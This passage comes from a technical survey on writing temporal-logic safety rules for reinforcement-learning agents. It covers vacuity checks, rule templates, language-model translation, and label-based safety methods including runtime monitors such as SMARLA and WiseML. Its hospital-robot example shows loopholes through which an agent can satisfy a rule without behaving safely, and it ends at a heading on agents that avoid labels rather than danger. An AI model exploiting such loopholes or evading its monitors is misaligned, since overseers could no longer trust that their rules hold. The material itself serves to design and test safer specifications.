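The vacuity score describes what a trained agent does, but it doesn't show whether a clause influenced the training. Bacchiani proves that we can get a misleading answer to that question even if we weaken the clause, train a second agent and compare the two.

On the lake, replacing *reset* with "true" removes the last clause and leaves F goal ∧ G ¬hole. Every run that satisfies the full formula also satisfies this weaker one, so both eight-move paths earn the full reward under either formula. Suppose the agent trained on the full formula avoids *act* and the one trained on the weaker formula goes through *act* and *reset*. The clause may have caused the difference, or each agent may have picked one of several equally good paths by chance.

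The general theorem applies to any two formulas where satisfying the stronger one guarantees satisfying the weaker one. If some policy satisfies the stronger formula with probability 1, that policy is optimal for both. This holds for a single reward at the end of the run and for the particular progress bonus that Bacchiani used.

To see how common such problems are, Bacchiani examined 173 published specifications for reinforcement learning tasks (149 formulas and 24 reward machines). A program tried to weaken each of their 4,526 parts. Only 631 of the parts, about 14%, had a weakened version that passed a basic check of its suitability for an experiment.

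The most common problem, which affected 3,482 parts, was that weakening one part gave the same formula as weakening another. In G(act → F reset), for example, replacing *act* with "false" makes the clause always true, and so does replacing *reset* with "true". Retraining on the weakened formula therefore can't show which of the two mattered. The audit shows that researchers can't rely on weakening as a routine test. It doesn't show that agents satisfy these 173 specifications vacuously, because it involved no training.

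A better experiment uses two specifications that exclude each other. Bacchiani trained 50 agents to reach the goal through *act* and 50 to reach it without touching *act*. Both specifications were achievable and offered the same task reward, so no policy could be optimal for both. The two groups learned clearly different behaviour, so the specification influenced training.

### Which checks help?

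Some defects are visible in the formula alone. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a program that reports formulas that are always true or never true, conditions that add nothing to the others, and parts that could be false without changing the meaning. They ran it on 87 specifications that 30 people had written with a graphical tool for requirements about cars. Twenty of these people had little or no experience with requirements, and ten worked in industry.

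The program flagged 19 of the 87, five of them because they were always true or never true. In a separate survey, a participant with a background in logic had to express that a car's speed v will, at some time in the first 30 seconds, go over 100 and stay there for 20 seconds. The answer was

F[0,30](v > 100 → G[0,20] v > 100)

No car can break this rule. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment and the implication is true. If the speed is above 100 throughout, it is above 100 for the first 20 seconds, which also makes the implication true. The participant should have written "and" instead of "if … then".

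A formula can pass these checks and still be wrong. The faulty hospital rule G(person → F[0,2] slow) would pass all three, while the intended rule would fail one because its "if a person is near" condition is redundant. When nobody is near, slow W ¬person is already true, so G F[0,2](slow W ¬person) means the same as the full rule. The redundant condition does no harm and makes the rule easier to read, so an engineer would be right to ignore the warning.

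Simulation can reveal problems that depend on the system, if someone counts how often the rule applied. Dokhanchi and colleagues simulated a car's automatic transmission and tested a rule about shifting from second gear to first and back. In 1,989 of 2,000 runs, the car never shifted from second to first, so only the other 11 runs tested the rule. An engineer who saw only that the runs had passed would think all 2,000 supported it.

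Another of their requirements is that the car exceeds a speed of 80 within ten seconds and the engine speed stays below a limit from then on. Like the survey answer, their formula mistakenly uses "if … then" in place of "and", so any run that starts below 80 satisfies it. The program reported that in 1,996 of 2,000 runs the car never reached 80 in the first ten seconds, so all of those runs failed the requirement as stated in English. The check correctly flagged a problem, but it couldn't show that the formula was the cause. Dokhanchi and colleagues took the result as a sign that they needed better test cases and left the formula unchanged.

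In *SafeManip*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) use this kind of counting to test robots that handle objects in simulated kitchens and on tabletops. One rule is that a robot must keep a stable grip on an object until it lets go. They divide the number of violations by the number of times the rule was triggered, so a robot can't score well just by rarely picking anything up. Runs that completed their task still contained violations, and in tasks that involved plating and serving food, successful runs had more violations per trigger than the average run (about 0.10 against 0.06).

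These figures rely on the exact position of everything, which the simulator provides but a real robot doesn't have. Counting triggers also wouldn't expose the hospital robot's loophole, so the engineer would need the vacuity test as well. In the trace with the gaps, a person appears twice and the robot breaks no rule, so the score would be zero violations in two opportunities.

Concrete examples also help people who review specifications by hand. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a study of specifications for ordinary programs, an expert compared 300 reference problems with their English descriptions and had to provide a test case that exposed each reported error. This review found errors in 21 problems, and an attempt at a formal proof found one more. The expert was one of the paper's authors and knew the specification language well, so the result is weak evidence of how well a hospital manager would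 do.

For people without such training, *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes explanations that link each part of a formula to the original requirement, and also discusses timeline pictures. These ideas are sensible but may not help, since translating formulas into English also seemed sensible and made no measurable difference in the capture-the-flag experiment.

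Supporters of temporal logic can answer that people don't have to read formulas without help. A formula has an exact meaning, so a program can search for a run with any property the engineer cares about. No program can do this reliably for an instruction in plain English. The two experiments at Lincoln Laboratory aren't evidence against this use of formulas, since no participant had a program that searched for losing runs.

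The hospital's engineer could ask for a run that satisfies the rule although a person comes near and the robot is never slow:

rule ∧ F person ∧ G ¬slow

With the strong next, the shortest answer is {person}; {}. The engineer might accept this, because the person was near for only one step. They could then ask for a run in which someone also comes back after leaving, and the shortest answer is {person}; {}; {person}; {}. The program can find this loophole without any knowledge of hospitals, but only if the engineer thinks to ask about people who come back.

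Hurley and colleagues suggest relying less on the engineer's imagination. A program could use STL's robustness values to generate varied runs that only just satisfy a formula, and show them to people. If the hospital's rule were written with distances and speeds, one such run would have a person swaying between 1.9 and 2.01 metres from a robot at full speed. A program could also choose runs that satisfy one candidate formula but not another, as in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026). In either case, a nurse who doesn't know temporal logic could say whether the robot should have slowed down.

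## Do templates, restricted languages and language models make formulas easier to write?

An optimistic explanation for the mistakes people make with temporal logic is that they usually know what they want but make errors when translating it into symbols. They leave out G, read U as W or put a condition one step too early. If so, software should be able to prevent such regular mistakes. Templates can supply the G that people forget, and restricted languages can exclude the U that they misread. If a language model can turn an English sentence into the right formula, an engineer may never have to look at temporal logic, much as most programmers never look at machine code.

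The tools don't have to cover every possible formula, because many real requirements fall into a few kinds. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) worked with 678 instructions for a mobile robot that visits places, carries objects and takes photos. Eight templates were enough to express 674 of them, although the researchers chose the templates after looking at the formulas, and a different robot would need different ones.

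### Filling in a pattern

Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett published a collection of such templates in 1999 and called them property specification patterns. Each pattern pairs a common kind of requirement with a formula that has blanks in it. The response pattern is for requirements in which one event must lead to another:

G(trigger → F response)

An engineer who wants every call button answered fills in a template with *call* and *answer* and gets G(call → F answer). The template supplies the "always", the "if" and the order of events.

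For the hospital robot's speed rule, the same pattern gives G(person → F slow). This includes the G, but it allows the robot to slow down an hour later, and only for a moment. Schön and colleagues' list also has an immediate version, G(trigger → response), which their simulated mine rover uses to hold still whenever a person is near. In the hospital, this becomes G(person → slow), which closes the loophole of the visitor who keeps stepping in and out of range. But it is equivalent to G(person → (slow W ¬person)), which requires the robot to be slow already when someone appears. The rule's two-step window doesn't fit the pattern.

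An expert can add patterns for a particular system. One of the mine rover's covers blasting:

G(explosive → (¬deadline_60 U ¬blast_zone))

Whenever the rover places a charge, it must leave the blast zone within 60 seconds. A clock outside the formula makes *deadline_60* true when the time is up. The operator only has to name the spot and the time limit. In a hospital, an expert could similarly write one pattern for slowing down near something, and the staff could fill in people, beds or trolleys. Any mistake in the pattern would appear in every rule made from it.

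Users still need to know what a pattern means. "Stay out of the ward until you have been to the cleaning station" fits a standard pattern, but Dwyer and colleagues write that pattern with W and Schön and colleagues write it with U. Only U requires the robot to go to the cleaning station at all. Someone choosing "avoid until" from a menu could easily misread "until" in the same way that people misread the symbol.

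### Smaller languages

Another approach is to give engineers a language in which many mistakes can't be written. SpectRL, which Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani introduced in 2019 for reinforcement learning, has four constructs:

| Construct | A finite run satisfies it if |
|---|---|
| Eventually b | b is true at some step |
| φ Ensuring b | the run satisfies φ, and b is true at every step |
| φ₁ ; φ₂ | the run can be cut in two so that the first part satisfies φ₁ and the second satisfies φ₂ |
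| φ₁ or φ₂ | the run satisfies φ₁ or φ₂ |

Here b is a condition on a single state. The frozen-lake task becomes "Eventually goal Ensuring ¬hole", and the trip from s to t and back becomes "Eventually t; Eventually s". The semicolon always puts the second task after the first, which prevents the usual mistake with "and".

The restriction also helps with training, because a program can turn any SpectRL specification into a graph of small tasks. In an example from Jothimurugan and colleagues, a robot must go through one of two corners of a warehouse and then to a goal, but the second corner has no direct path to the goal. An ordinary learner gets the same reward at either corner and may settle on the wrong one. Their algorithm, DiRL, trains a separate policy for each step between places, estimates how often each policy succeeds, and picks the route with the highest product of success rates.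 If both steps through the first corner succeed 90% of the time, that route scores 0.81.

In exchange, SpectRL gives up "next", "until" and any rule of the form "whenever this happens, that must follow". It also can't require the robot to keep patrolling forever. The closest it comes to the hospital's rule is

Eventually delivered Ensuring (slow or ¬person)

which again has no two-step window, because the condition after "Ensuring" applies to one step at a time. There is a less obvious difference on infinite runs. A run satisfies a SpectRL specification as soon as some beginning of it does, so the speed limit lapses once the robot has delivered its parcel. The robot could then race past patients on the way back, which F delivered ∧ G(person → slow) would forbid. Jothimurugan and colleagues call logical specifications more intuitive than rewards, but their experiments measure how well agents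 learn, not how well people write.

*Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks* (Zhao and Campos, 2021) describes a Microsoft language that is even closer to English, with five verbs: *reach*, *drive*, *avoid*, *minimize* and *maximize*. To *drive* a value into a target range means getting it there quickly and keeping it there as much as possible. The language translates this as G F in_range, limited to the steps left in the episode. But on a finite run, this formula only requires the value to be in range at the last step. The agent also gets reward for staying in range, so training should still produce roughly what the user meant, but a monitor that checked only the formula would accept much worse runs.

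### Asking to see what an agent does

The best evidence that people without training in logic can use temporal formulas comes from a system that hides them. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, let people search recordings of a trained agent. The user fills in drop-down menus for the first moment of a clip, the last moment and a constraint on what happens in between. The program turns these choices into an LTLf formula and finds clips that satisfy it. For a simulated car that starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4 and stays behind another vehicle, the formula is

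(lane_1 ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U lane_4)

In early trials, people typed free-form English requests about a frog crossing a road and a river. Many were too ambiguous for a program, such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log." The difficulty came from the English wording, before any formal notation was involved.

For the first study, Amitai and colleagues recruited 40 people online, trained them for about ten minutes and excluded two who had rushed. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions by matching queries to clips or to descriptions in English. The success rate was about 90% on four questions and lower on the other two, but still above the 25% expected from guessing. Two problems caused about 90% of the wrong answers. Some people mixed up "behind" and "in front of", and others misunderstood or ignored the constraint. The menus therefore confined most of the difficulty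 with time to one part of the screen, but didn't remove it.

The second study had 13 participants, all graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning. They had to find out what made a simulated car start crashing into others. The trigger was being in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. Eight participants used the menus, and five watched videos that an algorithm had picked out as important. Four of the eight and one of the five named the exact trigger. The groups are too small for a firm comparison, and the video group's first guesses were better. But the menu users could test a guess by asking for clips in which part of the suspected trigger was missing, and six of the eight revised their first idea. One menu user at first expected to see the agent trying and failing to do what the query described, and the interviewer had to explain that the system only shows clips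 that match.

Picking out behaviour to watch is easier than writing a rule. If a query is too broad, the user immediately sees some irrelevant clips and tries again. A rule has to classify every run correctly, including runs nobody has seen. The participants in the first study also only had to recognise the right query, so their 90% isn't comparable to the error rates of people who write formulas from scratch. A hospital could still use such menus to look for clips in which a person is near and the robot is moving fast, and the clips might show what the rule should be.

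### Translation by language models

The simplest way to test a translator is to compare the text of its formula with that of a reference formula, but this rejects correct formulas that are written differently. For example, G F[0,2](slow W ¬person) means the same as the hospital's rule but looks different. Most recent studies therefore use a program to check whether any trace satisfies one formula and violates the other. If none does, the formulas are equivalent.

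Schön and colleagues used this check in November 2026 on two large commercial models and on a small one that they had trained for the task:

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 678 instructions for a mobile robot | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| 1,992 sentences with complicated formulas | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| 599 commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

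The large models had one run each, and GPT-6 Astra had its reasoning effort set to low, so it could probably do better.

On the robot and rover tests, the small model fills in patterns. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", it identifies whether the command includes a visit, whether it includes something to avoid, and which place goes with each. A fixed program then assembles F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2. The result is always a well-formed formula, and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, can produce it in about a second. For routine commands to a robot whose propositions are already fixed, the optimists are close to right. The main reservation is that a language model had reworded the rover's commands, and Schön and colleagues note that instructions written by people are scarce.

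In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026), language models translated English into formulas less accurately as the formulas got longer and more deeply nested. The test sentences came from random formulas, which a program put into stilted English and language models then reworded. On 5,900 pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 got 69% right and GPT-5.5 got 67%, both with a few examples in the prompt, though these models have since been replaced. An earlier benchmark, *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), had only 43 sentence-and-formula templates, which made this drop harder to see.

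Some of the errors in Bayat and colleagues' test came from faulty questions. The researchers reviewed the rewordings that every model had got wrong and rewrote 29.3% of all the rewordings in the benchmark, after which the average score rose by about ten percentage points. So language models can also distort a formula when they put it into English, which is a problem for anyone who relies on them to explain formulas.

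Real requirements bring different difficulties. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* tested six models on 15 sentences from real software documents, and the researchers judged the answers by hand. GPT 5.2 did best on a first attempt, with 83% of its answers right. That model is no longer current, but the study is useful for the kinds of mistakes it found. One sentence allowed a manual override except under two conditions. Models often wrote a formula that allows the override when neither condition holds but doesn't forbid it when one of them does. Only 17% of the attempts at this sentence were right.

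Across the whole study, wrong answers left out part of the requirement 32 times and had a badly formed proposition 29 times, but lacked an expected temporal operator only 18 times. The models' mistakes were therefore typically less about notation than people's are. The hospital's engineer had to choose propositions before writing any formula, and a translator that makes up its own propositions makes those choices for the user, even when the user hasn't requested it.

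Automatic checks catch few errors of this kind. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a fairly small model that also had to match each phrase to the right proposition. A program confirmed that 86% of its formulas were neither contradictory nor always true, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference. At least 58% therefore passed the checks but were not equivalent to the reference. With Mistral-7B, another small model, *LTLGuard* (2026) raised the share of well-formed formulas from 10% to 93%, but only about 40% had the right meaning.

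An equivalence check also requires the two formulas to use the same propositions. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), the translator may reasonably choose its own names for propositions, so the paper uses other language models as judges and compares their verdicts with an expert's. Scores from these judges don't measure quite the same thing as scores from equivalence checks.

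Students got much less help from earlier models. *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues, 2025) reports on a course on the B-Method, in which a specification describes a system's states, operations and the invariants that must always hold. The students wrote one specification without ChatGPT and a later one with it. The average mark fell from 78% to 60% for six students in 2023, when the free version was GPT-3.5, and from 73% to 71% for ten students in 2024, when it was GPT-4. ChatGPT helped somewhat with finding which operations to specify, but not with finding or writing invariants, which are the closest thing in B to a safety rule. Students who relied on it less tended to do better. With no control group and so few students, the study can't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse, and it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

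### What a fluent translation leaves undecided

Even a perfect translator has to choose when a sentence has two meanings. Suppose a nurse tells the robot to go to the pharmacy and then to the ward while avoiding the lobby. This could mean avoiding the lobby for the whole trip or only after the pharmacy:

- ¬lobby U (pharmacy ∧ (¬lobby U ward))
- F(pharmacy ∧ (¬lobby U ward))

A robot that starts in the lobby breaks the first rule at once but can still satisfy the second. If a language model returns only one formula, it makes this choice for the nurse, who may not notice that there was a choice. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a program that returns a formula for each reading when a phrase like "while avoiding" can attach to different parts of the sentence. The paper tests the program on a small set of example sentences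 chosen to show that the method works.

The hospital's speed rule has a harder problem, because its loophole is already in the English. A benchmark would mark a faithful translation as correct, since the reference formula would have the same loophole. High scores therefore show that models can translate sentences accurately, but not whether the hospital's sentence was the right one. Somebody has to judge that, and people often misjudged formulas even for a simple game of capture the flag.

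### Can the model ask?

Besides producing a formula, a language model could ask the user what they meant, translate the formula back into English or show example runs.

Bayat and colleagues' system does the second of these. A program turns the formula into English by fixed rules, and the user confirms it before the robot acts. Fixed rules avoid the distortions that language models introduced in the benchmark, but they can bring back the original ambiguity. The program renders φ U ψ as "φ holds until ψ holds". Many people would read this as a weak until, so they would confirm slow U ¬person without noticing that it requires the person to leave. People rated Quansah and Bonnah's explanations highly for fluency and accuracy, but these ratings don't show that a reader would spot a wrong formula.

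*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) lets the user set a target, such as 95% correct translations, and has them choose between candidate answers only at steps where the model's confidence is too low to meet it. In tests, the method met its targets with few questions to the user. It can't help when the model's confidence is high but the sentence itself is wrong, as with the hospital's rule.

A language model could also be shown what the robot does now, but a model that had seen recordings of a robot braking at every third step might write a rule that allows it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, found a similar problem with C programs. They gave GPT-5.5 and two other models a written requirement together with code that might contain a mistake. When the code was wrong, the models sometimes wrote a specification that it still passed,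 because the specification was too weak or described what the faulty code did. More elaborate prompting didn't fully solve this.

Example runs are more promising. If a model detected the loophole, it could generate a question for a nurse, such as "If someone steps out of range for a moment and comes back, should the robot have slowed down?" The evidence that this would work is indirect. Beginners on the Alloy website improved when the site showed them where their formula went wrong, but the site already had the right answer. In the second capture-the-flag experiment, drawing runs made no measurable difference. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* comes closest to this idea, since the person only labels runs and answers questions in plain language, but the method has not yet been tested with human users.

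## How much can be specified with labels alone?

Human judgements of an agent's runs can serve as the whole specification. For example, a nurse can watch a run and label it as one where the robot should have slowed down, without reading or writing a formula. For many safety rules, an engineer can also compute the label with a few lines of ordinary code instead of using temporal logic.

Labels are most attractive when people can recognise a violation but can't state the rule. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) gives the example of a car leaving its lane, which may be acceptable at low speed to avoid an obstacle but not at high speed on a clear road. A person watching could distinguish the two cases, but a fixed limit on time outside the lane would treat them alike.

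### What people can label

| What gets a label | Hospital example | Use in training | Use in monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state or step | "The robot is too fast here" | Penalise or block that step | Raise an alarm at that step |
| A step, with a cost and a budget for the total | 1 for each step at which the robot is too fast, with an average of at most 2 per run | Maximise the reward within the budget | Add up the costs and compare them with the budget |
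| A whole run | "This delivery was not acceptable" | Work out which steps lead to rejection and penalise them | Predict whether people would reject the current run |

If an engineer labels some states *bad*, the agent must never enter them, which is written G ¬bad. The label implies the "always" (G), so the engineer can't forget to specify it. But the hospital's rule depends on how long someone has been near the robot, so it can't be expressed by labeling states that contain only the robot's current position and speed.

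### The hospital robot's rule as a counter

The engineer can add the missing history to the state as a counter. It goes up by one at every step with a person near and returns to zero when nobody is near. A step is bad if the count is three or more and the robot is not slow. For the earlier trace in which the robot never slows down, this gives:

| Step | Person near | Slow | Count | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
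| 0 | no | no | 0 | no |
| 1 | yes | no | 1 | no |
| 2 | yes | no | 2 | no |
| 3 | yes | no | 3 | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | 4 | yes |

The first bad step is step 3, where the formula also becomes impossible to satisfy.

On infinite traces, the counter and the formula always agree. A visit is an unbroken series of steps with a person near. If a visit lasts one or two steps, the formula requires nothing and the count never reaches three. If it lasts longer, the formula requires a slow stretch that begins by the third step and continues until the person leaves. The robot must therefore be slow from the third step onwards, which is when the count is three or more.

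On finite traces, the formula with the strong next and the counter can disagree only when a run ends during the first two steps of a visit. On the trace {}; {person}, for example, the formula is false, but the counter records no bad step, which is the intended result. A formula with the weak next gives the same result, but to write it the engineer has to know that there are two kinds of "next".

The same method works for any safety rule that a finite monitor can check. The engineer forms the product of the environment and the monitor, as in training with an automaton, and labels a product state *bad* if the monitor reports a violation. The agent then follows the rule if and only if it satisfies G ¬bad. The hospital's rule needs only four memory values: 0, 1, 2, and 3 or more. Li and colleagues' VIGIL paper cites Schneider's result that a runtime monitor can enforce only safety properties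 that an automaton can recognise from the stream of events. A step label with enough memory can express all of these. It can't express a liveness property such as F delivered, but it can express a deadline for delivery.

So simple rules like the hospital's need no temporal operators, but someone still has to choose the counter. An engineer could easily write "more than three" instead of "three or more". The studies of mistakes in temporal logic don't show whether people would make fewer mistakes with counters. The counter also has the same loophole as the formula. If a visitor keeps stepping in and out of range, the count goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and the robot never has to slow down.

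The engineer could make the counter keep its value when nobody is near and reset it only after three empty steps in a row. The count would then go 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, and a robot still fast at the visitor's third appearance would break the rule. The earlier repair of the formula also requires the robot to stay slow during the gaps, so the hospital would have to decide which version it wanted.

### Costs with a budget

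A hospital might accept a few brief violations if the alternative is a robot that hardly moves. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) allows for this by giving every step a cost C as well as a reward R. The agent has to maximise its expected reward while keeping its expected cost within a budget b:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ b

If each bad step has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0, a budget of zero means the agent must satisfy G ¬bad with probability 1. A common training method, PPO-Lagrangian, multiplies the cost by a weight and subtracts it from the reward. The weight rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. The designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty, but the agent can still break the rule many times before training converges.

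The budget limits only the average across runs. Without discounting, a robot that speeds past people for two steps in every run meets a budget of 2. A robot that never speeds in 98 runs out of 100 but speeds for 100 steps in each of the other two also meets it.

Counting bad steps can also favour the wrong action, as the penalties did in Littman and colleagues' example of an agent that may get stuck in a bad state. If the state records the first violation, the designer can give a penalty of 1 for it and none for later bad steps. Without discounting, the expected total penalty is then the probability of breaking the rule.

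### Learning from verdicts on longer stretches

Labelling every step takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to learn step costs from verdicts on whole runs or parts of runs. This is difficult because the verdicts don't show which step was at fault.

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) copy the label given to a stretch of steps onto every step in it. An unsafe step is then always labelled "unsafe", while a harmless step's label varies with what else happened in the stretch. A neural network trained on these labels classifies a step as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe stretches than in safe ones.

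Suppose the hospital robot passes a linen cupboard in 30 runs, and staff reject 20 of them because the robot later speeds past a patient. The method would wrongly treat passing the cupboard as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with sufficient feedback, the ideal version of their method errs only by treating safe behavior as unsafe. An agent that stays within the budget for the learned costs therefore stays within the true budget, though it may take needless detours.

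Only labeling each step separately is certain to remove the mistake. The researchers used single-step labels in their tests with small obstacles and their driving tests. In the driving tests, untrained agents were so unsafe that an evaluator would have had to reject every long stretch, so the network would have learned nothing.

Low and colleagues assume that the agent knows neither the costs nor the budget. Their labels record whether a run has been acceptable so far. They also assume that a run can't recover from a violation, so the hidden rule must be a safety property. If a run is acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40, the first violation happened in steps 21 to 40.

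The neural network gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the estimated probability that the run is still acceptable. If three steps have factors of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.30, the product is 0.29, and the third step accounts for most of the drop. The method uses the negative logarithm of each factor as its cost, which gives 0.01, 0.02 and 1.20. If the designer wants at least 90% of runs to be acceptable, the budget is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. An ordinary CMDP method can then train the agent with these costs.

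This was tested on 12 simulated tasks with a hidden limit of 25 on the total cost. With about 2,600 to 8,800 labelled runs per task, the average cost was below the limit on every task. It was still below the limit with only 1,000, although agents sometimes earned much less reward.

These numbers understate the labelling required. In the 1,000-run tests, the network received a verdict every 20 steps, or 50 verdicts for a run of 1,000 steps. A person could provide all 50 by marking when the first violation happened, but that mark is itself a label on a step. With a single verdict at the end of each run, 5,000 runs were not enough on two of four tasks. On one of these, the average cost was 50.8, about twice the limit.

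### Learning a monitor from labelled runs

Researchers can also use labelled runs to build a monitor for a trained agent. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) trained one to predict violations from the agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of the future reward from each available action.

Few exact states occur often enough to learn from, so SMARLA groups similar ones. It divides each Q-value by a chosen number d, rounds up, and groups states that have the same results for every action. With d = 0.2, 3.07 and 3.11 both become 16, while 3.25 becomes 17. In the highway task described below, this reduced 115,730 states to 136 groups.

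SMARLA then describes each run as a list of the groups the agent visited. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, learns to predict from this list whether a run will be unsafe. The forest updates its estimate of that probability at every step while the agent acts. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of the estimate's 95% confidence interval reaches 50%.

The researchers tested three agents. One moved a cart to balance a pole and broke the rule if the cart went too far from the centre. Another drove an underpowered car up a hill and broke the rule if it crossed the left border. The third drove on a three-lane highway and had to avoid collisions. Each test used 1,000 new runs.

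| | Cart and pole | Hill | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled runs for training | 2,200 | 2,200 | 4,000 |
| Unsafe runs among them | 215 | 279 | 222 |
| Violations predicted in the test | 99 of 99 | 132 of 132 | 40 of 59 |
| Safe test runs with a false alarm | 11 | 2 | 46 |
| Average number of steps left after an alarm | 104.5 | 74.2 | 3.1 |

Zolfagharian and colleagues' monitor gave excellent results on the cart and the hill. On the highway, it missed about a third of the collisions, and about half its alarms were false. They report that it classified 96.6% of highway runs correctly after ten steps, but only 59 of the 1,000 runs ended in a collision, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have scored 94.1%. They say the warnings came about halfway through a run, which on the highway left an average of only three steps to react.

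Part of the difficulty may be that the list of visited groups leaves out useful information. Adding how often the agent visited each group made the highway monitor more accurate later in the run, but the monitor then raised false alarms in 67 safe runs. Neither version records the order of the visits. SMARLA might therefore struggle with a hospital rule such as "go to the cleaning station before the ward", because good and bad runs could visit the same groups.

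SMARLA also requires a definition of a violation. In all three tasks, the researchers labelled runs with a simple test on single states, such as whether the car had collided, so the monitor learned to predict violations that a program could already recognise.

### Writing the patterns by hand

Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues, in *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe WiseML, a system that needs no labelled runs but requires an engineer to write the rules. The engineer fills in one of four temporal logic patterns and gives the context in which it applies:

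- Absence: A never happens.
- Universality: A is always true.
- Precedence: B doesn't happen before A.
- Response: whenever A happens, B eventually follows.

WiseML blocks actions that would break a rule and reduces the agent's reward for trying them. In 150 randomly generated grid worlds, it blocked every violation, and agents learned up to 55% faster than without it.

Absence and universality can be specified by labeling single steps. Precedence also needs one bit of memory to record whether A has happened. Of the four, only response cannot be specified with step labels, because it sets no deadline for B.

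The published formulas also show how easily a hand-written rule can go wrong. In the notation used here, the formula for absence of A in a context C is C → G ¬A. Read strictly, it forbids A forever if C holds at step 0, and otherwise forbids nothing. The program switches on a monitor whenever C arises, which is closer to G(C → ¬A). The arrow may be informal shorthand for switching on the monitor, but an engineer who copied the formula into another tool would get a different rule.

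WiseML's perfect score isn't comparable to SMARLA's results because WiseML only has to recognise an action that breaks a written rule, while SMARLA has to predict violations several steps ahead. Mallozzi and colleagues make a fairer comparison between WiseML and a method by Saunders and colleagues, in which a person blocks dangerous actions and a program learns to imitate those decisions. They argue that a learned blocker can recognise a wider range of violations, while hand-written rules give more assurance because the monitor always blocks what the engineer specified. A learned blocker would therefore suit the hospital better if staff could recognise dangerous behaviour but couldn't list its causes.

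### How many labels do people have to give?

Most of these experiments used programs to produce the labels, but in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person supplied them. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights of a small drone and stopped each one that seemed unlikely to pass through a gate. This produced 45 unsafe flights, each labeled at the step where the researcher intervened.

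| Method | What the labeller judges | Amount of labelling | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues | First unsafe step | 200 flights, 45 of them stopped | One researcher |
| Low and colleagues, human test | Whole run | 100 runs for each of three training sessions | One person |
| Low and colleagues, main tests | Whether the run is acceptable so far | About 2,600 to 8,800 runs per task | Program |
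| Chirra and colleagues, one comparison | Stretch of a run | About 1,950 queries | Program |

In the human test by Low and colleagues, a two-legged simulated robot had to avoid falling for 150 steps. Agents trained with their method still fell in 33% of test runs, compared with 50% for Chirra and colleagues' method. This shows that a person can provide useful labels in an afternoon.

Feldman and colleagues used their labels to build a warning system that raises an alarm when the current state is close enough to one the labeller marked as unsafe. To set the threshold, the system measures the distance from each unsafe example to its nearest neighbour among the other unsafe examples. With 25 examples and a target of missing at most 20% of unsafe runs, the threshold is the 21st smallest of these 25 distances. The 20% limit holds on average if future runs resemble the labelled ones, but there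 is no limit on false alarms.

Such guarantees require many runs when failures are rare. With N unsafe examples, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), so guaranteeing a miss rate of 1% takes 99 unsafe examples. If the hospital robot fails once in 1,000 runs, staff would have to watch about 99,000 runs to collect them. Simulated failures could reduce this number, but the system can still miss a kind of failure that nobody has labelled. In one test, the researchers collected collisions from only one side of a room, and the miss rate rose sharply when the drone started its flights on the other side.

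Guarantees about training can be even more demanding. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies agents that learn from yes-or-no human judgements and must follow the constraints throughout training. The main term in its upper bound on the number of questions grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the permitted distance from the best safe policy, so halving ε multiplies this term by 256. A particular task may need far fewer questions than the bound allows.

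### When labellers disagree

Random labelling mistakes seem manageable. When Low and colleagues flipped 10% of the verdicts, agents on three of four tasks kept their average cost below the limit. On the fourth, the cost went over the limit even with 5% flipped.

Disagreements between people usually aren't random. One nurse may accept a speed that another finds frightening, and both may become stricter after an accident. A model trained on their pooled labels could learn a compromise that neither would accept.

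Feldman and colleagues suggest building a separate warning system from each person's labels and checking whether each system also detects the states the other person marked. If both do, the hospital can pool the labels. If not, it can keep both systems and raise an alarm when either detects danger. This respects both people's limits, but the robot may stop more often than either person would want. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which people's preferences reflect an unknown mixture of objectives and no labels show which preferences concern safety.

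### When the agent avoids the labels instead of the danger

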